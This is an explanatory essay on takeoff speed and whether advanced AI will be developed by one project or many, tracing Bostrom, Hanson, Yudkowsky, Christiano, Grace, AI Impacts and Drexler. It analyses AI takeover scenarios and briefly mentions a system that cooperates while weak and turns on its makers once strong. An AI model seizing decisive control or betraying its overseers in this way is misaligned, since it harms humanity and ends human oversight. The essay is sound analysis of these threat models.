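# Slow takeoff, AI services and the assumption of many developers in AI governance

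## The earlier expectation that one project would win

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that could steer advanced artificial intelligence towards good results. Since about 2023, most proposals in the field have been for rules that cover several leading companies at once, on the assumption that several companies will be at or near the front when the rules begin to matter. The best-known writing of a decade earlier described a single project that pulls far ahead of all others and takes control of the future. Accounts of this shift usually credit the ideas that AI would improve gradually ("slow takeoff") and that it would arrive as many specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent. Neither idea clearly implies that there will be many comparable developers, and the older writing already contains much of the dispute over whether they do.

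Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), a *takeoff* begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general reasoning, and ends when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The length of a takeoff is separate from its start date, so someone can think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a week. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which for Bostrom could be a dictatorship, a world democracy, or a body of global norms strong enough to enforce itself. An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor dominates, and *multipolar* if several remain and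 none can dominate the rest.

### Takeoff speed against the gap between rivals

In his case for a single winner, Bostrom compares how long the takeoff lasts with how much time separates the first project from the second.

In his fourth chapter he sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to negotiate treaties and for people to try one approach after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years; existing institutions can react, but nobody has time to build new ones. A fast takeoff is over in minutes, hours or days, and humanity's fate then depends on whatever preparations people made beforehand. Bostrom concedes that a fast takeoff sounds fanciful and that nothing in history resembles it. He nevertheless thinks slow takeoff improbable, for a reason that he puts as a ratio:

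rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The effort comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world, and the system itself. The system contributes almost nothing at first, but if it keeps improving, it may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point past which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else together. From then on, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next, and growth is exponential even if recalcitrance stays constant. Bostrom suspects that recalcitrance may well drop around human level. A project with working software could buy thousands more computers to run it on, and a system that had just learned to read with understanding could master the contents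 of the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

In one numerical example, Bostrom supposes that people supply a constant amount of effort, c, and that the system's ability, I, doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software progress combined. Because constant effort yields exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I. If the system then adds its own ability to the effort, dI/dt = (c + I) × I. At the crossover, where I equals c, total effort has doubled. The next doubling of ability takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months ability has grown a thousandfold. The curve goes to infinity at month 18, which is physically impossible, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration.

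If his example included a rival on the same curve, six months behind and copying nothing, the rival would have not quite quadrupled its capability when the leader completed its thousandfold gain. The leader would still be six months ahead, but it would be more than 250 times as capable, even if neither team had better ideas than the other.

Bostrom admits that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve near human level and that he cannot exclude a slow takeoff, for instance if the first human-level system already needs a supercomputer and its owners cannot cheaply add more hardware. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group that went through the book in 2014, rebuilds the chapter as a chain of premises, including some the chapter never states, and disputes the argument. One premise is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.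 If improvements get harder at about the rate at which the system gets better at finding them, the explosion does not happen.

The other length of time is the gap between rivals. Bostrom lists six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The Soviet fission bomb came in 1949, about 49 months after the American one, while the two countries first put people into space about one month apart in 1961. The other four gaps were between 4 and 60 months, and Bostrom concludes that a few months to a few years is typical of strategically important projects. Better surveillance might shorten the gap, but he doubts that it could close it, because some teams will have better staff or better luck, and a team that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it watches the leader closely.

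Six Cold War races are a small sample, and all six involved large hardware and two governments that spied on each other. Bostrom remarks that software, the closer comparison, is hard to measure this way because developers release it in instalments. These limits matter little to the argument about a fast takeoff, which needs only that rivals are usually more than a few days or weeks apart. The sample comfortably supports that. It is much weaker evidence about the gap between two commercial AI laboratories that hire from each other and read each other's papers.

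If a fast takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leading project finishes its takeoff before any other project begins. Its competitors are then still at or below the human level, and it can stop them from ever catching up.

Bostrom also drew the opposite conclusion for slow takeoff. In his fifth chapter, he writes that if takeoff lasts many years or decades, several projects could plausibly go through it together, with none ever gaining an overwhelming lead. The 2014 book that readers most associate with a single winner therefore already contained the argument that slow takeoff leads to several powers. But Bostrom denied that slow takeoff was likely.

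Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could go either way. In his example, takeoff lasts one year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. The leader could still dominate even though both projects are in takeoff at the same time for half a year, because it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12 and the follower does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first goes over the top and starts rolling down. On this account, the outcome depends on how quick the last stretch is compared with the gap between the projects, so the length of the whole takeoff can mislead.

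He considers forces that work against a front-runner. Followers can copy it, and governments can tax it, break it up or seize it. He thinks imitation may weaken once the gap is wide, since a laggard on an older technology platform may be unable to use what the leader discovers. An AI system could also keep secrets better than a company, because its parts would have no separate interests and no competitor could hire them away.

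A project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to impose a world government. In 1946 it proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom lists what holds human organisations back: aversion to risk, moral limits, confusion about consequences, fear of being overthrown by their own allies, and cost. He expects most of these to constrain a superintelligent agent less, and concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would be more likely to form a singleton than the United States was.

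Later readers remembered a simpler version of this argument. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports hearing people speak of an "original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", in which one AI, built by one project, goes through an intelligence explosion on its own and wins. That is a fair account of what the earlier work emphasized, but it leaves out that the argument was conditional.

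### Many-actor pictures before 2018

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued at length with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether one AI project would win out over the others. The institute later published their blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

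Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use those tools to improve them again, and keep everything to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart's team seemed as well placed as any small group could be to use self-improving tools to get ahead of everyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

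Hanson then listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when past wins help a firm win again. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when they buy inputs from one another. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced far less unequal results than the origin of life had, mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he took that as a good sign for the future.

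Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and said the real subject was "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He added several factors of his own, starting with how differently the competitors are built and what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He concentrated on these two and on how earlier gains compound, and used all three to explain why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should accumulate advantage faster than human tool teams.

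Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where growth would happen. In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and he accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the world economy. He rejected a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from weaker than a single human to stronger than everyone. His arguments were compatible with very fast growth spread over many firms. Neither side had much evidence about AI itself. Hanson relied on past accelerations in economic growth, of which he counted no more than three large ones, and Yudkowsky relied on a mechanism that nobody had yet observed in a machine.

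When *Superintelligence* appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the same objection with figures. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on the book, included his dissent in her 2014 post *Superintelligence 7*. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a coalition, because a small group with a better method still does less research than everybody else combined, and because selling a technology is normally more profitable than hoarding it. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

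One commenter objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the whole economy if it can defeat armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. But his figure for the rise a project needs depends heavily on its budget. By the same arithmetic, a team that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a hundredfold rise.

Christiano and Bostrom agreed more than this exchange suggests. Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The two disagreed about whether such fast changes would happen. Grace observed at the time that few people believed a single project would dictate the future, often because they rejected the rapid takeoff described in Bostrom's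 previous chapter. The single-winner view was prominent but not generally held, even among people who joined a weekly discussion of the book.

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, wrote a short note on which takeoff speed people should want. They judged that a slow takeoff was "more likely to lead to a highly multipolar scenario" because a company that had developed general AI commercially would probably license copies for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. They were not sure that multipolar outcomes were better overall, but saw some advantages. A multipolar outcome would stay closer to the existing balance of power and depend less on the good behaviour of any one system, which might cooperate while weak and turn on its makers once strong.

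Their "slow" is not Bostrom's, and Bostrom's own durations shift a little between chapters:

| | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, chapter 4 | minutes, hours or days | months or years | decades or centuries |
| Bostrom, chapter 5 | hours, days or weeks | between the two | many years or decades |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | days, weeks or months | (no such class) | years or decades |

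A three-year takeoff is moderate under the definitions in Bostrom's fourth chapter but slow under those in the Oxford note. Two people could therefore use different words for the same forecast, or use the same word for periods that differ by a factor of ten. Christiano's 2018 definition instead concerns how quickly world output doubles.

The note also helps to explain why so much early work focused on fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended that people push events towards a slow takeoff where they could, but that safety researchers concentrate on a *fast* one. A slow takeoff would make the danger visible and prompt perhaps hundreds of times more work, so early work would matter most in a fast takeoff, when that help would not arrive. Bostrom similarly advised activists to plan for scenarios in which governments and other large players are inattentive, even if other scenarios are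 more probable, because a few individuals can change more in those scenarios. Some of the literature's attention to a lone project therefore reflected a judgement about where effort would be most useful, rather than simply a forecast.

Research on the alternative had begun on a small scale. Bostrom gave the eleventh chapter of his book to multipolar scenarios. In January 2015 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, held a workshop on them, and Grace (2015) announced the resulting list in *Multipolar research questions* on 11 February. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* contains some thirty proposals about the paths to such a world, life within it, and safety. Several address the weak point in Bostrom's historical sample. They concern how far ahead the leading team in ordinary software tends to be, how often the lead changes, and how "lumpy" AI progress has been,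 meaning how much of it came in large jumps that one project might keep for itself. Others concern the future of voting when anyone with money can turn it into new agents, or whether competition would produce an outcome that nobody wanted. Hanson also proposed a three-year study of a multipolar scenario, in a document on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. These were mostly questions and plans, so they show that people took the many-actor future seriously before 2018 but do little to show that it was likely.

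### Racing, keeping pace and surviving

"Many actors" can mean at least three things, and people in the later debate often switch between them. It can mean that many developers race to build advanced AI, that many developers stay comparable in capability while AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or that many independent powers remain afterward.

Different policies depend on different claims. Safety rules for several companies make sense as soon as several are racing, even if one will later leave the rest behind. Relying on competitors to keep each other in check works only if they stay comparable throughout the takeoff. The hope that the present balance of power will survive depends on how power is distributed after the takeoff.

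A race can end with one winner. In Bostrom's year-long takeoff, two projects are under way at once, and the outcome is still a singleton. The worry about racing is also older than the expectation of many lasting competitors. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) warns that laboratories and countries in a race may neglect safety, and he cites a 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Power can also become concentrated even if no developer pulls ahead of the others. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise promising projects on their territory if they saw a takeoff coming, so three evenly matched companies in one country could become one national programme. Equally strong rivals might instead agree to a common authority that could enforce its decisions, which would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The Baruch Plan would have created a similar authority for nuclear weapons.

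The inference also fails in the other direction, because many powers can remain even if only one developer ever reaches the frontier. Grace pointed out that the copies of an AI program could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage if different parties controlled them. For example, a company might sell versions adapted to each buyer's goals. Its AI would in one sense have taken over the world, but those versions would be acting for much of society. This is the licensing case in the Oxford note. It requires only that the developer prefer selling its system to keeping it, so it could happen without a close race or a slow takeoff.

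## The 2018 arguments that AI progress would be continuous

On 24 February 2018, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace each published reasons to doubt that AI would make a sudden jump, Christiano in an essay on his blog, The Sideways View, and Grace in a collection of arguments on the AI Impacts website. Grace remarked that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. Both wrote mainly about *continuous progress*, meaning progress without a sudden jump above the earlier trend. Such progress can still be very quick. They touched only briefly on the separate question of how many developers would take part in it.

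### A slightly worse machine, slightly earlier

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, because a worse version is easier to build. He also argued that the slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both premises hold, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker systems have already transformed. Christiano therefore thought "slow" slightly misleading, since on his view AI has large effects sooner than in a fast takeoff. In the fast takeoff he rejected, weak systems matter little until one system matters enormously, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

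Christiano turned this into a prediction that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. World output now takes roughly 25 years to double, which is a little under 3% a year. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, or about 9% a year before 41%.

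The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, the prediction would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles. The one-year doubling can follow immediately, so an economy that doubled over four years and doubled again in the fifth would count as a slow takeoff. Christiano said that the process would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to respond in time unless they prepared in advance.

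Much of the essay replies to arguments for a jump. Some people expected AI to depend on a missing insight, a "secret sauce", but Christiano thought this was rare in the history of technology. Others expected a jump once AI could improve itself, and he answered that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. He also argued that if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world. The reward would have been six months of absurd profits. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the general pattern of continuous progress.

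The objection Christiano took most seriously came from evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans developed science and came to dominate the planet. If AI development went the same way, a small step past some point would turn a nearly useless system into an overwhelmingly powerful one. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technology or science. A trait that isn't being optimised can change abruptly once selection for it begins, because easy improvements have gone unused. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

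The blogger Scott Alexander later explained this with an analogy in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A company that has forgotten to set up a sales department will see its sales jump on the day it sets one up, but few companies forget to do so. He also applied the evolutionary comparison to AI's timescale, though he called the comparison forced. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans are a little over 1% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from that level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

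Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, wasn't satisfied with Christiano's reply. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published log of their argument, he pointed out that humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He argued that some small design changes therefore bring a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might come across one. He granted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are deliberately looking for generality. The dispute is over a single case, which shows only that a jump is possible. Alexander, who found much of Yudkowsky's wider position plausible, ended up thinking that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

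### Measuring a jump in years

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced her collection as an attempt to write down arguments from private conversations. The collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, reviews the reasons to expect a jump in progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, for most of them, describes what evidence would strengthen the argument.

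AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. The researchers extend the earlier trend to the date of a new development and calculate how many years the old rate of progress would have taken to close the gap between them. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The largest jump in the group's chart of computer chess, in 2007, was a little over five years.

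One argument on the page is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI and each step makes the next one easier. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate the world, so there must be a further reason to expect it of this one. The group added that such an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might look like one to people living through it. Someone could therefore accept everything on the page about jumps and still expect Bostrom's explosion.

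AI Impacts concluded that copying an AGI can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but can't produce one alone. The argument that it could is that a developer with one AGI can run a huge number of copies for very little extra effort, so the world's total intelligence might jump almost overnight. But all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, and on each one it replaces a player that was slightly worse.

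An argument from thresholds is harder to answer. Boats may improve gradually for centuries, but once they can reach the next island, steady technical progress suddenly has a large effect. AI Impacts replied with an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it. Bullet speed then jumps, but value for money doesn't, because buyers pay far more for the better gun. This reply works only if manufacturers know in advance where the threshold is and roughly what reaching it is worth. Yudkowsky later attacked Christiano's essay for making the same assumption.

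AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress convincing, but called the question open because many thoughtful people disagreed. It started from the view that technologies very rarely seemed to jump ahead by more than about ten years' worth of progress. It had confirmed about five such jumps when it wrote the page, and had not finished counting.

### What the historical record shows

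AI Impacts' larger count, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, began in 2015 and reached roughly its final form in April 2020. The researchers collected technologies that people had suggested as cases of sudden progress, chose measures they could find data for, and calculated how far each new data point rose above the previous trend. They covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. In 20 of those trends, they found a total of 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which were equal to at least a century.

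Many of those jumps came in trends so sparse or erratic that a departure from them proves little. Grace therefore judged which ones were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and called these "robust". Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
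| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
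| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The researchers had picked trends that they suspected of containing jumps, so they treat this as a loose upper limit on how often an arbitrary trend contains one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately put 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" category. Its author assumed, for the sake of comparison, that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8%.

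Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. Large and robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. This is a problem for the 2018 page, which relied heavily on such jumps being rare.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy warships used as the baseline had been growing faster than exponentially. On a curve that fits them better, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

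The Atlantic crossing is a real example of the threshold argument. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919, an aeroplane with enough range crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, although aeroplanes had not improved abruptly that year. Grace thought that people who tracked the separate trends for planes and rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with the ballistic missile.

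Other results support AI Impacts' reply about guns. The 16 trends in features such as an object's size had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with about 0.3 for the six trends closest to a product's purpose. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but the evidence, which is weak, does not clearly show that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

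Only two of the trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. As Grace said, two isn't many, and the image data covered only a few years. She also noticed that the rate of progress had at some point changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She had not checked this carefully. If the pattern is real, a jump often starts a period of faster progress, and people who saw one in AI should expect faster progress afterwards.

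### Yudkowsky's objections in 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat with him. He first rejected the test. His main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of very fast growth to measure. He thought regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep weaker AI from showing up in the growth statistics. For example, a company with the technology for a true self-driving car might still be waiting for approval when the world ended, because an AI powerful enough to end it wouldn't need permission. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build the things AI could help make, such as factories, solar panels, robots and the contents of data centres. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling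 or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

Yudkowsky next objected that an earlier system with nearly the same technology as a later one may have almost none of its effects. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies away if each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, but grows without limit at 1.001. He said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. So even if a slightly worse AI comes first, we might be unable to infer from that what it could do.

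Christiano answered that AI will contribute more and more to AI research, until people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people would alone. He expected AI at that point to take about a year to double its impact, while Yudkowsky's view implied weeks or less. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so Christiano was also describing an explosion, but one that would start at about the speed of the human research it was overtaking. He reasoned that if some system could explode in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have started first.

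A day later, Yudkowsky added that he now thought the essay's central assumption was that there is no valuable secret about how to build AGI. For Christiano to be right, many powerful actors would have to know which path led there, know that it was profitable, and already be spending heavily on it. Otherwise one group might spend a billion dollars on the crucial path before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky could imagine such a world, and thought semiconductor manufacturing came close to it, but he said that big moments in technology usually happen under other conditions. The Wright brothers, for example, were not at the centre of the world's transport spending. Even in semiconductors, he noted, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage that others lacked.

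Christiano had partly answered this the day before. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked like a leap because a large laboratory had entered a field of lone programmers and small teams. He guessed that the world then spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AI became dangerous. By that point, a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already tried the easy improvements. He accepted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending went from $100 billion to a trillion in a single year. When Yudkowsky asked whether investment in the hundreds of billions would be enough, Christiano wrote that at that level "it is hard to pull ahead (though could still happen)".

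This part of the exchange bears most directly on the number of developers. Christiano defended the claim as a forecast about investment, and it doesn't follow from the premise that a worse AI is easier to build. He and Yudkowsky did not settle on a bet in that conversation, partly because Yudkowsky expected few observable signs before the end. Christiano argued for a slow takeoff but, according to Astral Codex Ten, still gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

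### From continuous progress to several developers

In the first sentence of his essay, Christiano conflated whether AI progress is sudden or continuous with how many people are involved in it. He contrasted fast takeoff, "a breakthrough within a small group", with slow takeoff, "a continuous acceleration" spread across the broader economy or a large firm. A company with tens of thousands of staff could therefore improve its AI steadily for five years, outgrow everyone else, and fit the description of a slow takeoff throughout. In 2021 he put Google at 1% of the American economy and imagined it and its peers at 10% to 20%, adding that wide adoption "doesn't have to mean that many people".

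Grace opened her post by asking whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world, and offered the arguments about jumps as a way to make progress on that question. She granted that a takeover could happen "without a step change in anything", but thought this less likely and left the reasons for another time. AI Impacts wrote that a decisive strategic advantage "arguably" requires a large discontinuity. So in 2018 the inference from continuous progress to many actors depended on a plausible opinion that neither had yet defended at length.

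Later summaries linked slow takeoff to many developers more firmly. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a slow takeoff leaves the outcome mostly to ordinary political and economic competition, while a fast one gives complete control to whoever has the first AI. But he made an exception for a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies.

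For continuous progress to imply several comparable developers, several other things have to be true:

- The slightly worse system has to belong to someone else. Christiano's argument about money shows that somebody would have wanted to build it six months earlier. That somebody could be the same company, which would then have six months of extraordinary profits to spend on staying ahead.
- The gap between developers has to be short compared with the pace of progress, which is Bostrom's point about lags. Suppose capability doubles as fast as output does in Christiano's test, and a rival is six months behind on the same curve. The leader is 9% more capable when doublings take four years, 41% more when they take one year, and 64 times more capable when they take a month. At no point does the curve jump.
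- What the leader learns has to reach its rivals, whether they copy it, buy it or hire the people who know it.
- A small edge must not be enough to decide a conflict. A slightly better weapon may be worth only slightly more in a market, and still win a war.
- Investment has to be spread over the path that turns out to work, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

Christiano had reasons to believe some of these. In 2014 he argued that technologies usually spread because selling them is more profitable than hoarding them. But these are claims about markets, secrecy and war, and evidence that technological trends are smooth can't establish them. When he summarised the essay for an online forum, he wrote that an early and rather poor AGI would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. He did not expect it to do so when it actually arrived, because the rest of the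 world would have changed by then. That change would protect other actors only if they also had systems that were nearly as good.

A jump does not guarantee a single winner either. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, yet the Soviet Union had a bomb about four years after the United States. The size of a discontinuity is how far a technology is ahead of the past trend, not how far its developer is ahead of the nearest rival, and rivals can catch up without repeating the whole of the old trend. Still, a sudden jump makes a large lead more likely, especially if it comes as a surprise, while gradual progress gives others more chances to notice and respond.

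### Two meanings of "slow"

Christiano's slow takeoff lasts a few years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition, and Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could end with one winner or many. Someone who accepts both Christiano's forecast and Bostrom's reasoning should therefore not assume either outcome. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, however, count a few years as slow, so on their definitions the same forecast would favour several winners.

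A reader could learn from Bostrom that slow takeoff leads to many powers, hear from Christiano that takeoff will probably be slow, and conclude that there will probably be many powers. This inference fails because Bostrom and Christiano use "slow" for timescales that differ by a factor of ten or more. No single text from 2018 makes this mistake outright.

The two definitions also start at different points. Bostrom's takeoff begins with a human-level machine, while Christiano's four-year doubling may come earlier, driven by systems well below human level. The world could meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff and then build a human-level system that becomes superintelligent in a week, which Bostrom would call a fast takeoff. Bostrom's own numerical example of an explosion follows a smooth curve.

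People disagreed about the terms so often that participants in a 2019 summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed them at length and produced *Redefining Fast Takeoff*. Later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the one a millimetre away. Kokotajlo's 2019 objection starts from the same observation, that a soft takeoff may still be quick compared with one project's lead.

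### What readers took from the essay

Some readers on the forum where Christiano shared his essay said it had changed their minds. One reported moving towards continuous takeoff mainly because of the passage on chimpanzees, and another reported a strong shift from a position of ignorance. A third had associated slow takeoff with existing institutions coping, but now saw that it could mean upheaval before AGI arrived. Another commenter later ranked the arguments among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety of recent years. One reader moved the opposite way, having expected a better case from someone who had thought about the subject for so long.

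The people who said they had changed their minds said they had done so about continuity, or about how strange the world would look beforehand. None of them said they now expected more developers. One commenter, however, wrote that a sufficiently slow takeoff would produce several competing superintelligences, some of which would probably not share human goals. This commenter considered a slow takeoff more dangerous in some ways, because a safe system would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier, and said that some plans would work only if takeoff was slow and others only if it was fast.

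## Drexler's 2019 model of AI as many services

Christiano and Grace argued about how suddenly AI would improve, but said little about what form advanced AI would take. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, worked on that question at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that superhuman ability in every field could come from a growing collection of task-focused systems, without anyone building a single machine that does everything. He called this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

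Drexler had shared the text as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, so people in the field were reading it both before and after Christiano's essay came out. Scott Alexander welcomed the finished version in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, writing that work in the field had become less readable and less revolutionary since Bostrom's book. He also complained that Drexler's claims all start to sound the same after a while.

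In the CAIS report, Drexler called the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he did not forecast slow progress. He expected ordinary harms, such as misuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people thought. But he also expected developers to have some warning, because similar but weaker systems would surprise them many times before any system could surprise them enormously. Small aircraft, for example, crashed before large ones, and machine vision failed on handwritten digits before it failed in self-driving cars.

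### What counts as a service

In Drexler's model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system returns the translated text.

In Drexler's model, an AI service has a bounded task but can have broad knowledge. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to choose the right word. But if its developers reward it for quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something other than translation lowers its reward. Drexler supported this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Bostrom had used the thesis to warn that a brilliant machine could have terrible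 goals. Drexler pointed out that such a machine could equally have a goal that it completes in one second. An agent with plans for the indefinite future has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, but doing so would make a translator worse at translating.

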